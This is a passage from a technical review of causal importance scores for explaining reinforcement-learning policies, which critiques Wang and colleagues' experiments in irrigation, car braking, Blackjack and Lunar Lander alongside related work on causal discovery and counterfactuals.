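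### Finding the graph from data

A wrong arrow in the causal model can change the ranking of the features without making the model fit any worse. In the one-step example, S1 causes S2, and all the noise is normally distributed. A model with the arrow reversed, where S2 is pure noise with a larger spread and S1 = 0.4 × S2 + noise, fits the records exactly as well as the true one. But under the reversed model, the score of S1 falls from 6.68 to 1 and that of S2 from 3.64 to 3.24, so S1 goes from the most important of the three features to the least important.

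Wang and colleagues suggest that causal discovery algorithms could supply the graph when nobody knows it. The PC algorithm, a classic example, tests which variables become independent once the values of others are known, and looks for graphs that would produce the same pattern. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning by Doing* that several graphs can imply the same pattern, so these tests can't distinguish them. For example, if rainfall affects irrigation only through humidity, then rainfall and irrigation are independent once we know the humidity. The same would be true if irrigation affected rainfall only through humidity.

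Other methods choose between the two directions by making assumptions about the noise. If the noise in the one-step example were spread evenly over a fixed range instead of following a bell curve, the highest possible value of S2 could occur only when S1 was also at its highest, while a middling value of S2 could occur with many values of S1. An equation that predicts S1 from S2, which is the wrong direction, would therefore have remainders that vary much more for middling values of S2 than for extreme ones, so they wouldn't be independent of S2. Methods based on linear equations with non-Gaussian noise use this kind of dependence to rule out the wrong direction. Additive-noise methods use a similar test for nonlinear equations, where the remainders in the wrong direction are usually dependent even if the noise follows a bell curve.

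Time order helps too, because a transition arrow can only point forward. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, also assume that no feature of the next state directly affects another. The direction of every arrow is then known, so one test per input-output pair is enough. An input gets an arrow to an output if the output still depends on it once all the other inputs are known. They then fit a neural network to each output, using only the inputs with an arrow to it. Together, the networks form a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next.

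Yu and colleagues use this model to trace an action forward through the variables it affects to the reward, as Madumal and colleagues did with a graph drawn by experts. They can also train the policy on the model, so training and explanation use the same model of the environment. A stricter threshold for keeping an arrow gives a sparser graph, which is easier to read but predicts less accurately.

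But their graph has no intra-state arrows, so it would not be enough for Wang and colleagues' scores. It could improve the scores of earlier features, but those of current features would still equal saliency. For the car, the test would also wrongly remove the arrows from both the distance left and the distance travelled, because each adds no information once we know the other.

Experimenting also helps an agent learn the causal model. Cai and colleagues let their agent intervene on parts of the state during training and observe what else changes. An intervention affects only what lies downstream of it, so their program can work out the causal order from these changes. It then removes unnecessary arrows from the causal graph. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that actions can set state variables directly. Few environments allow such direct control, so Cai and colleagues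 had to build their own simulator of faults in a communication network to test the method.

Recent research mostly uses discovered graphs to train better policies, not to explain existing ones. *CausalGDP* (2026) learns which states and actions affect later states and rewards, and uses the result to guide a policy. It learns the graph with NOTEARS, an existing algorithm that searches for a graph by numerical optimization. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the probability of each arrow together with the equations, and includes several earlier time steps to capture delayed effects. An irrigation model might need this if water took days to affect growth. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) lists explanation as one use of explicit graphs, alongside planning and exploration. A graph that improves the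 reward may still be inadequate for importance scores, because the reward may not depend on the arrows that matter to the explanation.

Images are harder still, and Wang and colleagues name them as a limit of their method. A single pixel is rarely a sensible cause, so one first has to find variables, such as the position of a ball, and then work out how they affect each other. *CauSight* (2025) trains a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to produce a causal graph from an image. The model learned only a narrow range of cases from imitating synthetic examples of causal reasoning, so a further stage of training rewards it for finding correct arrows and avoiding false ones. Even a correct graph would show only which variables affect which, and computing a score would still require measurements of each variable and an equation for it.

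## How earlier states and actions affect the current action

The equations used to score the current state can also be used to score earlier states and actions. Wang and colleagues chain together copies of the one-step causal model, one for each time step, so that the state and action at one step affect the state at the next. To score an earlier feature, they recover the noise at every step, change the feature at its own step, and recompute each later state and action up to the current action. Temporal importance is the resulting change in the current action, or in its Q-value, per unit of change in the feature. They score an earlier action the same way, except that the intervention overrides the policy at that step. The policy responds as usual at all later steps.

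Every copy uses the same equations, because Wang and colleagues assume that the causal relations don't change over time. Only the recorded values and the noise differ between copies. One set of equations, fitted to neighbouring steps from anywhere in the records, therefore works for a chain of any length. The assumption would fail if a seedling responded to water differently from a ripe crop, or if the policy was still learning during the recorded runs. Adding the crop's age to the state would fix the first problem but not the second.

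How quickly earlier states lose importance depends partly on the environment. In the irrigation problem, 30% of each day's humidity carries over to the next, so less than 3% of a change in humidity is left after three days. Crop weight carries over in full, so an increase in weight three days ago would change today's watering almost as much as the same increase today.

### A policy that corrects its errors

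The policy also determines how quickly the past fades. Suppose S is a boat's distance from its course and A is the steering correction:

S(t+1) = S(t) + A(t)

A(t) = −0.5 × S(t)

Each correction halves the remaining distance. The table shows the effects of a change of 1 in the state three steps ago and, separately, of a change of 1 in the action three steps ago.

| Step | State raised: change in S | State raised: change in A | Action raised: change in S | Action raised: change in A |
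|---|---|---|---|---|
| t − 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| t − 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| t − 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| t | 0.125 | −0.0625 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

The earlier state changes the current action by −0.0625, and the earlier action changes it by −0.125. The action has twice the effect because the policy starts correcting a changed state immediately. An intervention on the action overrides the policy, so the correction starts one step later.

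For a policy A = −k × S, a change in the state n steps ago changes the current action by −k × (1 − k)ⁿ. The sizes of these effects differ greatly between policies:

| Policy | Current state | 1 step ago | 3 steps ago | 10 steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = −0.1 × S | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.073 | 0.035 |
| A = −0.5 × S | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0005 |
| A = −S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = −2.5 × S | 2.5 | 3.75 | 8.4 | 144 |

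The better a policy corrects errors, the less its past states appear to matter. The third policy removes the whole error in one step, so no earlier state affects its current action. The first policy reacts one fifth as strongly to the current state as the second does. But it leaves most of each error in place, so the state ten steps ago matters about 70 times more to the first policy than to the second. The last policy overshoots. Each correction puts the boat one and a half times as far off course on the other side, so older states have higher scores.

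A low temporal score can therefore mean that the earlier event was trivial, or that the policy worked hard to undo it.

### Splitting the effect of an earlier action

One way to tell these cases apart is to split the effect of an earlier action into the part that passes through later decisions and the part that passes through the environment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) does this for settings where several agents act in the same environment. It explains an outcome rather than an action, but the outcome can be any later variable, including the current state.

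In the boat example with k = 0.5, raising the action three steps ago by 1 raises the current state by 0.25. Had the two later actions stayed as recorded, the state would have risen by 1. The policy's corrections removed the other 0.75. The formula of Triantafyllou and colleagues is

total effect = effect through later actions − reverse effect through states

The first term keeps the original action as recorded but gives the later actions the values they would have had after the change. This lowers the current state by 0.75. The second term starts from the full counterfactual and returns the original action to its recorded value, leaving the later actions at their counterfactual values. This moves the current state from 0.25 above the recorded value to 0.75 below it, a change of −1. The total effect is −0.75 − (−1) = 0.25, which is small because two large effects nearly cancel.

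Adding the effect through actions to the plain effect through states, which is +1, also gives the total in this linear case, but not in general. Suppose an early action would have unlocked a door, and the agent later tries the door only if it is unlocked. In the recorded run, the door stayed locked and the agent didn't get through. Changing only the agent's behaviour has no effect because the door is still locked, and changing only the door has no effect because the agent still doesn't try it. Both plain effects are therefore 0, although the total effect is 1. The reverse effect is −1, because locking the door again stops an agent who is already trying it, so the formula gives the correct total.

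It also assigns the whole effect to the door. Taking the steps in the opposite order would assign the whole effect to the agent, and the total would be just as correct. When states and decisions have an effect only in combination, how that effect is divided between them is partly a convention.

Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated sepsis patient. In each round, an AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician can override it. In one case where the treatment failed, they estimate that overriding the AI at step 10 would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. About 46% of this effect passes through the clinician's and the AI's later actions, and about 54% through the patient's condition.

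They then divide the first part between the two agents with Shapley values, because the agents' separate effects don't add up to their joint effect, a discrepancy that reached 95% in their tests. They divide the second part among the later states according to how much knowing each state's noise would reduce the uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis case, nearly all of this part goes to the patient's state at step 13. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should bear only 73.5% of the blame, a figure that excludes the AI's share.

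A score of zero for an agent doesn't show that the outcome would have been the same without it. In a second experiment, a language model instructed two actors that delivered objects in a gridworld. When the experimenters forced one actor to pick up a different object, the language model changed its instruction and the actor went to a different destination. The language model still scored zero, because it can't move anything itself and the method had already credited the new route to the actor.

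Triantafyllou and colleagues use an assumption to select one counterfactual. Like additive noise, this assumption can't be confirmed from records, because for any Markov decision process there is a model that fits it and satisfies the assumption.

### Policies with and without memory

Like the watering rule, the boat's policy has no memory, so earlier states and actions affect the current action only by changing the current state. Bareinboim and colleagues show the corresponding property of the environment in a causal model, where later noise is independent of the earlier history given the current state and action.

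The past can have a nonzero total effect on the current action. In the boat example, the state three steps ago changes the current state by 0.125, and the policy multiplies that by −0.5, which gives the −0.0625. The −0.5 is the ordinary score of the current state. Temporal importance adds only the 0.125, which depends on the environment and the policy's earlier decisions.

A recurrent policy does carry something forward. It keeps an internal memory, updates it at every step, and uses it to choose the action. The chain then needs the memory as an extra variable, with an arrow from each step's memory to the next. A simple version of the boat remembers one earlier state:

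A(t) = −0.4 × S(t) − 0.1 × S(t−1)

Raising the previous state by 1 changes the current action by −0.1 directly. It also raises the current state by 0.6, which changes the action by another −0.24. The total effect is −0.34, so a method that measures only the direct effect or only the indirect effect will understate it.

In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that introduced causal importance) measured how earlier observations affect Q-values through an agent's memory. They calculated how strongly the Q-values at the end of a run responded to each earlier observation, keeping the other observations as recorded, and converted the results into shares that sum to 1. This is a direct effect because later observations can't change in response to the earlier one. They trained agents with seven kinds of memory on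 ten games, each with a version that showed the full state and one that hid part of it.

The shares were spread over the whole run for every kind of memory and every game, even when the game showed the full state. In that case an agent doesn't need to remember anything, so the shares should be concentrated on the latest observations. The measure uses Q-values, so some of the spread may reflect changes that are the same for all actions and therefore don't affect the choice. But the group also found that an unfamiliar situation could contaminate the memory and disturb the policy's behaviour long afterwards. A trained network with a memory may therefore still depend on the past even when the Markov property means that a good policy can ignore it.

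### Five steps of Blackjack

Wang and colleagues tested a longer chain on Blackjack. They joined five copies of the model and measured how each earlier feature and action affected the Q-value at the last decision, step 4. The importance of the player's hand and of the dealer's card stayed about the same however early the change was made. The importance of the player's actions rose towards the last step.

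The flat lines follow from the rules. The dealer shows one card for the whole game, so raising its value at any step raises it by the same amount at the last step. The hand is a running sum, so if the player keeps drawing the same cards, one extra point at any step is still one extra point at the end, unless it takes the player over 21, changes how an ace counts or changes an earlier decision. The result shows that the fitted networks had learned to copy one number and add to another. We learn little about the policy from this, but it is a useful check on the chain, especially because the 50,000 training games contained only about 76,000 decisions, or 1.5 per game, so games with five decisions must have been rare.

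The rising line for actions is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues explain that an action far in the past should generally have a smaller impact on the current one. The overshooting boat is a counterexample to this general rule, and Blackjack has a more specific problem because sticking ends the game. In any game that reaches step 4, every earlier action must have been a draw. The only alternative was to stick, and if the player had stuck at step 2, there would have been no decision at step 4 to explain.

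The chain still produces a number, which depends on the next hand that the fitted equation predicts after the player sticks. One could take sticking to mean that the player gets no card but the game continues. The final hand would then be lower by the value of the missing card, whether the player would have drawn it early or late, so this interpretation gives no reason for older actions to be less important.

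Additive noise gives an impossible result even here. Suppose a player with 12 draws a 3 and reaches 15. Among the draws that keep the player in the game, the average card is 5, so the equation predicts 17 and the noise is −2. If the player had stuck, the best prediction would be 12, and adding the same noise gives 10, although sticking leaves the hand unchanged. The card should affect the next hand only if the player draws it, and additive noise can't express this. The rising line may therefore come from the fitted model rather than from the game or the policy.

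### Errors that grow along the chain

A longer chain also gives mistakes in the fitted equations more chances to add up. Researchers who plan with learned models know this as the compounding-error problem, because the model's output at one step becomes its input at the next. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) gives the usual bound. If the model's error at one step is at most ε, and one step of the environment can stretch the gap between two states by at most a factor L, then the error after K steps is at most

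ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

For ten steps, this is about 2ε when L = 0.5, 10ε when L = 1 and 113ε when L = 1.5. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, also concludes that long predictions can quickly amplify small errors unless the learned dynamics shrink them.

Unlike an ordinary prediction, the counterfactual chain reproduces the recorded run exactly if nothing is changed, because the noise recovered at each step includes the model's error at that step. Errors arise only when the altered run departs from the recorded one.

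A small mistake in how a fitted equation responds to a change can grow over many steps. Suppose the fitted equation for the boat is S(t+1) = S(t) + 0.9 × A(t), which understates the effect of steering by 10%. With the policy A = −0.5 × S, the fitted model leaves 55% of each deviation after one step instead of 50%. The score of the state three steps ago becomes 0.083 instead of 0.0625, which is a third too high. The score of the state ten steps ago is 2.6 times too high, although both the true and estimated scores are tiny. With the overshooting policy, the same mistake gives a ten-step score of 23 instead of 144. The bound above concerns absolute errors, which stay small when the dynamics shrink them. Relative errors can grow under either policy, and they matter when comparing the importance of two distant steps.

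One could avoid the chain by fitting an equation that predicts many steps ahead directly. *Beyond Myopic World Models* argues that this replaces one difficulty with another, because the longer relationship is harder to learn. Explanations based on such an equation would also lose the recorded noise at the intermediate steps. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem. One of them, training several models and checking how much they disagree, could also show when a chain is too long for the data.

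### When the record stops informing the counterfactual

Even with perfect transition probabilities, a counterfactual can lose its connection to the particular run it is about, because only the recovered noise ties the two together. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that in models with discrete states, the altered run can drift so far from the recorded one that the record no longer provides any information about it. The counterfactual is then an ordinary forecast of what the new actions would do on average.

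The Gumbel-max model has a separate noise value for each possible next state. Observing that a patient moved to a certain state gives evidence about the noise for that state and for the others the patient could have reached, but not for states that were out of reach. If the counterfactual patient's condition is so different that the two patients share no possible next states, the observation does not change the probabilities for the counterfactual patient's next state.

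Kazemi and colleagues say that a recorded run influences a step of the counterfactual run if the recorded step and the counterfactual step share a possible next state. Requiring this at every step can leave almost no alternatives to the recorded run, so they also define a weaker condition, under which the counterfactual run must be able to return to an influenced step within k steps. Their program removes the parts of the model that break the condition and finds the best policy in what remains.

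In a 4 × 4 gridworld, the recorded agent had fallen into a dangerous square. The agent could reach the goal only when k was 7 or more, because at lower values every permitted run led to the same dangerous square. In a model of an epidemic with one infected person, the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. With no limit on drift, the best counterfactual was to vaccinate the infected person at the start, which ended the epidemic. Stricter limits ruled out that solution but still allowed policies that cut infections substantially.

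The epidemic example also shows that an answer can be worth keeping even when the record no longer influences it. Vaccinating the first patient is good advice, and the forecast behind it is correct, though not specific to what happened in that outbreak. To explain one decision, it would be more useful to mark the steps where the record stops mattering than to forbid them.

Whether the recorded transition stops affecting the counterfactual also depends on the assumed causal model, as the ranges in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* show. Suppose the recorded and counterfactual state-action pairs have no possible next states in common, and a certain next state has a probability of 0.5 under the counterfactual pair. With the Gumbel-max model, that probability stays at 0.5 after conditioning on the recorded transition. Across all compatible causal models, it ranges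 from 0.375 to 0.625 if the recorded transition had a probability of 0.8, and from 0 to 1 if the recorded transition had a probability of 0.25. In some models, then, the recorded transition fully determines whether that next state occurs.

Such ranges are a serious problem for chains because, as Lally and colleagues warn, loose ranges compound over several transitions. In a fairly predictable gridworld, the average width for one transition was 0.08, but in a more random version it was 0.55, even with two extra assumptions to narrow it. In a very random environment, the range for the effect of a distant step could therefore soon cover nearly every possibility.

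Wang and colleagues assume additive noise, so the chain adds the noise recovered from the record at every step, however far the altered run has drifted from it. This can be reasonable in Blackjack, because the next card in the deck doesn't depend on the player's hand. It is less plausible for crops, because the extra growth recorded on a mild day would be added in full even if the altered run were in a drought. The equations give a single answer in both cases and don't show that one is much less certain than the other.

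## Comparisons in irrigation, collision avoidance, Blackjack and Lunar Lander

Wang and colleagues tested their scores in four simulated environments. They drew each causal graph themselves, fitted its equations to recorded runs, and explained the actions in one example run. They compared their scores only with perturbation saliency, which they did not compute in every environment.

| | Irrigation | Car | Blackjack | Lunar Lander |
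|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Fixed formula | Fixed rule with two actions | Learned by Monte Carlo control | Learned by DQN |
| Fitted equations | Small neural network | Linear regression | Small neural network | Linear regression |
| Data | 1,000 runs, 10,000 samples | Not stated | 50,000 games, about 76,000 samples | 100 landings, about 25,000 samples |
| δ | 0.1 of each range | 0.1 after normalization | 1 point, or flipping the ace | 0.01 of each range, according to the sensitivity analysis |
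| Saliency | Computed | Worked out by argument | Not run | Computed |

### Irrigation

The irrigation comparison explains the policy's action on the day from the earlier worked example, when rainfall was 0.07, humidity 0.12, crop weight 0.44 and radiation 0.70, and the policy gave 0.67 water. Wang and colleagues report that their method has two advantages over saliency on this day.

The first is that rainfall gets a score, although the policy never receives it. This is a real difference. In the published equations, rain affects the action only through humidity, and each unit of rain adds 0.7 units of humidity, so rainfall should score 0.7 times as much as humidity, or about 0.42. Someone who knew the humidity equation could get almost the same number by multiplying humidity's saliency score by 0.7, so the extra information comes from having a model of the field.

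The second reported advantage is that humidity scores higher than it does under saliency, because humidity also changes the crop, "causing the action to change more drastically". Under the equations, humidity can score higher only after an unusually sunny day, and then only slightly.

The direct effect of humidity on irrigation is −0.603, as in the worked example. The path through the crop is the product of two slopes. An extra unit of crop weight raises irrigation by 1.6 × 0.442 / 0.6 = 1.179, where 0.442 is radiation² − 0.4 × humidity. If growth again depends on the previous day's water, an extra unit of humidity changes crop weight by

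0.056 × (0.442 − 0.6 × previous water)

Growth is highest when the bracket is zero, at a previous water of about 0.74. If the crop got less than this, extra humidity makes it heavier, which partly offsets the direct effect, as in the worked example. Extra humidity harms the crop, and the two effects act in the same direction, only if the crop got more than 0.74.

| Water the day before | Path through the crop | Total effect of humidity | Change in score |
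|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.029 | −0.573 | −4.8% |
| 0.5 | +0.009 | −0.593 | −1.6% |
| 0.74 | 0 | −0.603 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.613 | +1.7% |
| 1.2 | −0.018 | −0.621 | +3.0% |

The last row shows about the most water the policy could have given the day before, under full sun. The path through the crop therefore changes humidity's score by less than 5% in either direction. It raises the score only if the previous day's radiation was above about 0.8, which happens on roughly one day in five. If growth depended on the same day's water instead, the path would change the score by less than half a percent.

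Wang and colleagues say that the same applies to radiation. They are right, and even the percentages are the same, because humidity and radiation enter both the policy and the growth equation through the same combination, radiation² − 0.4 × humidity.

The score may be higher because the previous day was one of the sunny ones, but an error in the fitted equations is also a likely explanation. The network had three layers of four units each and had to capture a difference of at most 0.03 on a score of about 0.6. Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate the fit was, or compare the network's scores with the exact ones, which they could have calculated from their own equations.

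The irrigation problem could have provided a clearer example. For a seedling of weight 0.1 that received 0.2 water the day before, on a day with radiation 0.9 and humidity 0.2, the direct effect of humidity is −0.24, and the path through the crop reduces the total to about −0.17. The total differs from saliency by 28%, but it makes humidity less important rather than more.

### A car and two distances

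The car starts from rest and must reach the end of a road as fast as possible and stop there. Its state contains its velocity, the distance travelled and the distance left. At each step, the simulation updates the velocity and the distance travelled from the car's speed and acceleration, and then computes

distance left = road length − distance travelled

Under the policy, the car accelerates as hard as it can until the distance left falls to v²/(2e), where v is its maximum speed and e its maximum acceleration, and then brakes as hard as it can. The formula in the paper reverses the inequality, so the car would accelerate when the distance left is at or below this value and brake otherwise. It would then brake at the start, while standing still, and move backwards under the equations of motion. This is probably a misprint, because the text beside the formula describes the sensible rule, but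 Wang and colleagues repeat it in the journal version.

The rule uses the car's maximum speed rather than its current speed, so the policy ignores velocity. With a maximum speed of 10 metres per second and a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it always brakes 25 metres before the end. On a 40-metre road, the car would still be below its maximum speed at that point and would stop 10 metres short. The policy is therefore optimal only on roads long enough for the car to reach its maximum speed.

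In the published run, the scores for the distance travelled and the distance left both peak at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, around the switch from accelerating to braking. The score for the previous step's distance travelled has the same peak, shifted by one step. The current velocity and the previous step's velocity, action and distance left score zero throughout. Wang and colleagues consider their result more meaningful than saliency's because saliency would always give the distance travelled a score of zero.

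The scores show which features can trigger the switch and when, but not whether one matters more than another. The policy has only two actions, and near the switch, a change in distance can flip the action in only one direction. Any feature that can trigger the switch therefore gets the same peak of 0.502, which is the size of the switch divided by δ and then halved by averaging over the two directions. This value depends on the acceleration limits and δ.

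Some of the zeros are also uninformative. The previous velocity has a zero even though it has a causal path to the action, since a car that was slightly faster one step ago would now be slightly further along. The extra distance gained in one short step is so small that it could change the action only if the car was almost exactly at the critical point. The current velocity has a zero because the policy doesn't use it and it can't change the distances until the next step.

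The result for the distance travelled depends on one arrow in the graph, from the distance travelled to the distance left. Because of it, raising the distance travelled by δ lowers the distance left by δ, and the policy may switch. Raising the distance left by δ changes the policy's input directly and doesn't change the distance travelled. Either change can trigger the switch, so both features score 0.502.

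The simulation could instead reverse the causal direction by updating the distance left at each step and computing the distance travelled by subtraction. The recorded runs would be identical, and linear regression would still fit them perfectly. But raising the distance travelled would no longer affect the distance left, and the policy ignores the distance travelled, so the score for distance travelled would be zero, as it is under saliency.

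| Peak score | Saliency | Travelled → left | Left → travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 0 | 0.502 | 0 |
| Distance left | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| Distance travelled, one step earlier | Not scored | 0.502 | 0 |
| Distance left, one step earlier | Not scored | 0 | 0.502 |

The last two rows show the effect most clearly. One step earlier, the two distances carried exactly the same information about the car's position, but the published graph gives one the full score and the other zero.

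Wang and colleagues support the published arrow by arguing that, in the physical world, the length of the path driven causes the measured distance to the end. Moving the end of the road closer would change only the distance left, so the distance left does seem to be the effect. But if the starting line were moved back, the distance travelled would change without affecting the distance left. A more natural graph would include the car's position as a separate variable that causes both distances. In that graph, the position gets 0.502 and the distance travelled gets zero.

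The two methods disagree more here than anywhere else in the four environments, and the disagreement comes from a choice that no data could have corrected. This is also where Wang and colleagues say most firmly that only a causal model can provide the information, which is true in the sense that the information is in the model's arrow.

### Blackjack

The Blackjack state consists of the player's hand, whether the player has a usable ace, and the dealer's card. Cards come from an infinite deck, so earlier draws don't change the chances of later ones. The graph links the features and the action at one step to the features at the next. Wang and colleagues compare the action-based and Q-value-based scores over a single game and do not run the saliency method.

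In Blackjack, the action-based score of the hand is zero at most steps, because adding or removing one point rarely changes the decision. The paper calls these scores "bursty" and prefers the Q-value-based ones because the hand is intuitively crucial to the decision. Intuition is a reasonable check in such a simple game. But this argument favours Q-values over actions, and saliency could use Q-values too, so the argument isn't evidence for causal scores.

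The Q-value-based score has the same fault in at least one Blackjack case. The dealer draws until reaching at least 17, so a player who sticks with 16 or less wins only if the dealer goes over 21, and the chance of that doesn't depend on the player's hand. When the dealer shows a 5, the usual best strategy is to stick on 12, 13 or 14. Adding a point to a hand of 13, or removing one, therefore changes neither the action nor the true Q-value, and the hand scores zero on both measures. But the policy does use the hand, since it would draw on 11.

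The interpretation of the Q-value-based scores also has problems. Wang and colleagues first say that every feature is most important at step 1, and later in the same list that the ace is most important at steps 2 and 5. They attribute the high scores at step 1 to its closeness to the decision boundary. That would explain high action-based scores but not high Q-value-based ones, because switching actions near the boundary barely changes the Q-value. A better explanation for steps 2 and 5 is that flipping the ace changes the value of the hand a lot, whether or not the action changes, because a player with a usable ace can't go over 21 on the next card.

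Some results do match the rules, for the same reasons as in the five-step test. The dealer's current and previous cards have equal scores throughout. The current and previous hands also mostly have equal scores, except when changing the previous hand would have changed the previous action.

Wang and colleagues score the usable ace in Blackjack by flipping that feature while keeping the others the same. This can produce states that can't occur in the game. A usable ace counts as 11, so any hand that contains one is worth at least 12, but the flip can give a usable ace to a player with a hand of 9. They raise the same objection against saliency, and their method was supposed to remove the problem. Avoiding it would require a causal model of the cards that determine both the hand's total and whether it has a usable ace.

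### Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander is the most demanding of the four environments. The state has eight features: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, rotation speed, and whether each of the two legs touches the ground. The spacecraft starts upright at a fixed place with a random push, and must land on a flat pad while saving fuel. In the graph, both positions and the angle affect leg contact, and every feature affects the action.

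The scores for one landing have three peaks, which Wang and colleagues match to three phases:

| Phase | Steps | What the lander does | Features with high or rising scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall | 0–70 | Falls and tilts slightly to cancel the initial push | Angle, rotation speed, horizontal speed |
| Adjusting | 70–170 | Mostly fires the main engine to slow down | Vertical speed |
| Touchdown | 170 to the end | Steadies itself on the ground | Horizontal position, horizontal speed |

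These explanations are plausible, since the agent has to rotate to cancel sideways motion and vertical speed becomes more dangerous near the ground. But Wang and colleagues gave them after computing the scores, and one could think of a reason why most features should matter in some phase. Several of the explanations also concern the landing rather than the choice of engine. For example, they attribute the high score of the horizontal position at touchdown to the risk of ending up outside the landing zone. That would explain a change in the Q-value well, but they don't state whether these scores measure changes in the action or in the Q-value.

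The causal method and saliency give similar results, so the phases are not evidence for the causal method over saliency. The scores differ only for the positions and the angle, which also affect the action through the legs. The causal method gives the angle a higher score, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent actively manages its landing angle.

The linear equations make this difference hard to trust. Leg contact is either 0 or 1, and high above the ground, tilting the lander slightly leaves it at 0. The true effect of the angle through the legs is therefore zero for most of the flight. A linear equation has the same slope everywhere, so it predicts that a small tilt changes contact by the same small amount at every height. The policy then receives an input in which a leg is, say, 2% in contact with the ground, which never occurred in training. Unless the fitted slope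 is zero, which would leave no difference to explain, at least some of the angle's extra importance must come from this error.

A similar problem affects the scores for the previous step, which closely resemble those for the current step because so little changes in one short step. The exception is in the adjusting phase, where the previous angle scores higher than the current one. Wang and colleagues suggest that changing the earlier angle has a cascading effect on the flight, which makes physical sense because a tilted lander gets pushed sideways when it fires its main engine. But that push depends on the angle and the engine together, and a linear equation can only add their effects. In the fitted model, an earlier tilt would have the same effect on later states with the engine on or off, so the higher score in this phase mainly reflects the policy's sensitivity at the time.

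### How fair the comparisons are

Wang and colleagues conclude that their "quantitative and qualitative comparisons" show that the method captures the important factors. Of the four environments, only irrigation and Lunar Lander have numerical comparisons with saliency. In irrigation, the true difference for humidity is under 5% and usually in the opposite direction to the one reported. In Lunar Lander, the results are similar, and the differences depend on an equation that can't be right for most of the flight. The difference for the car is large, but it results from the arrow.

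The small one-step example is better evidence that the two measures differ, because its equations are known and its indirect path is strong. The total effect of S1 was −6.68 and its direct effect was +1. But the example was built to illustrate this difference, and it doesn't show how often such strong indirect paths occur in the environments that people train agents on.

Saliency was also a narrow choice of comparison. The paper cites SHAP, integrated gradients and the method of Puri and colleagues, but tests none of them. Testing them would have shown whether the proposed scores differ from other existing explanations, although they share the main limitation, since none accounts for how changing one feature affects the others. The causal Shapley values that Heskes and colleagues published in 2020, which can use the same graph, would have been a more informative comparison. If both methods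 had picked out the same features, the benefit would have come from the graph, while a disagreement would have shown readers something about the formula.

A more basic problem is the lack of an independent ground truth. Wang and colleagues could have tested whether the fitted model gives the correct total effect in irrigation and collision avoidance, where they wrote the equations, and in Blackjack and Lunar Lander, by changing a feature in the simulator and rerunning it with the same random numbers. But simulation can't show whether the total effect is the right thing to report, because that depends on what the person asking wants to know.

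The paper has no ground truth to compare against, so it relies on its authors' sense of what is reasonable. They also chose the environments, drew the graphs and designed the scores. No outside judges took part, although Madumal and colleagues had already tested causal explanations on 120 people in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*. The paper shows only one example run per environment, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary between runs or between fitted models.

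Wang and colleagues call the work a first step and list benchmarks and human evaluations among the remaining work. The experiments, which include a variable that the policy never sees, show that one can compute such scores from recorded runs and a graph. They don't support the stronger claim that these explanations are better than those from saliency methods.

### A causal score compared with random numbers

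*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* also claims an advantage for causal explanations, based on an experiment in CartPole and Lunar Lander with policies trained by A2C for 50,000 steps. It scores features by derivatives of the next state and leaves out the policy.

The main comparison is between causal attribution and a random baseline, and it measures stability, or how much a feature's score varies between similar states. The variance of the causal scores is 0.003 in CartPole and 0.023 in Lunar Lander, against 0.076 and 0.074 for the random scores. The survey presents the average reduction of 82% as a reason to trust causal explanations more than correlational ones.

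The comparison included no correlational method. The survey describes the baseline as one that "assigns uniform importance to all features", but a constant score would have zero variance and would have been the most stable. Numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, which is close to the reported values. The baseline was probably a fresh set of random numbers for each state, and almost any deterministic method with a reasonably smooth output would be more stable than that. Perturbation saliency might have been at least as stable as the causal score.

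The survey also checks the rankings against physics. In CartPole, the equations of motion explain why the pole's angle ranks first. One step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so each feature's next value is close to its current value and has a derivative of about 1 with respect to it. When the derivatives are summed over the whole next state, the angle's total is about a third higher than the other features' totals, because gravity makes a tilted pole rotate faster.

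In Lunar Lander, the horizontal position ranks first. According to the survey, this reflects the positioning required for landing, but the need to land on the pad comes from the reward, which the score doesn't include. In the air, moving the lander a metre to the side moves its next position by a metre and changes nothing else about its motion. The physics therefore doesn't explain why the horizontal position outranks the angle, which determines the direction in which the main engine pushes. The ranking's agreement with what a pilot would care about looks like a coincidence.

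The third check compares the predicted next state with the true one. The two correlate at 0.9997 in CartPole and 0.994 in Lunar Lander, but so little changes in one step that a model predicting no change would probably also do well. A harder test would be to predict the change in state, or to predict many steps ahead, as temporal importance requires.

The two studies' Lunar Lander results can't be used to check each other. Wang and colleagues find that the most important features change from phase to phase, while the survey gives one ranking for the whole environment. Even a perfect match would mean little, because one score measures the effect on the agent and the other measures the effect on the spacecraft.

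### Later comparisons

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication of the four experiments. One should be feasible, since the environments are small and, according to the journal version, the code is in a supplementary file. A useful replication would vary the graph as well as the random seed, because the car's scores depend far more on the graph than on chance.

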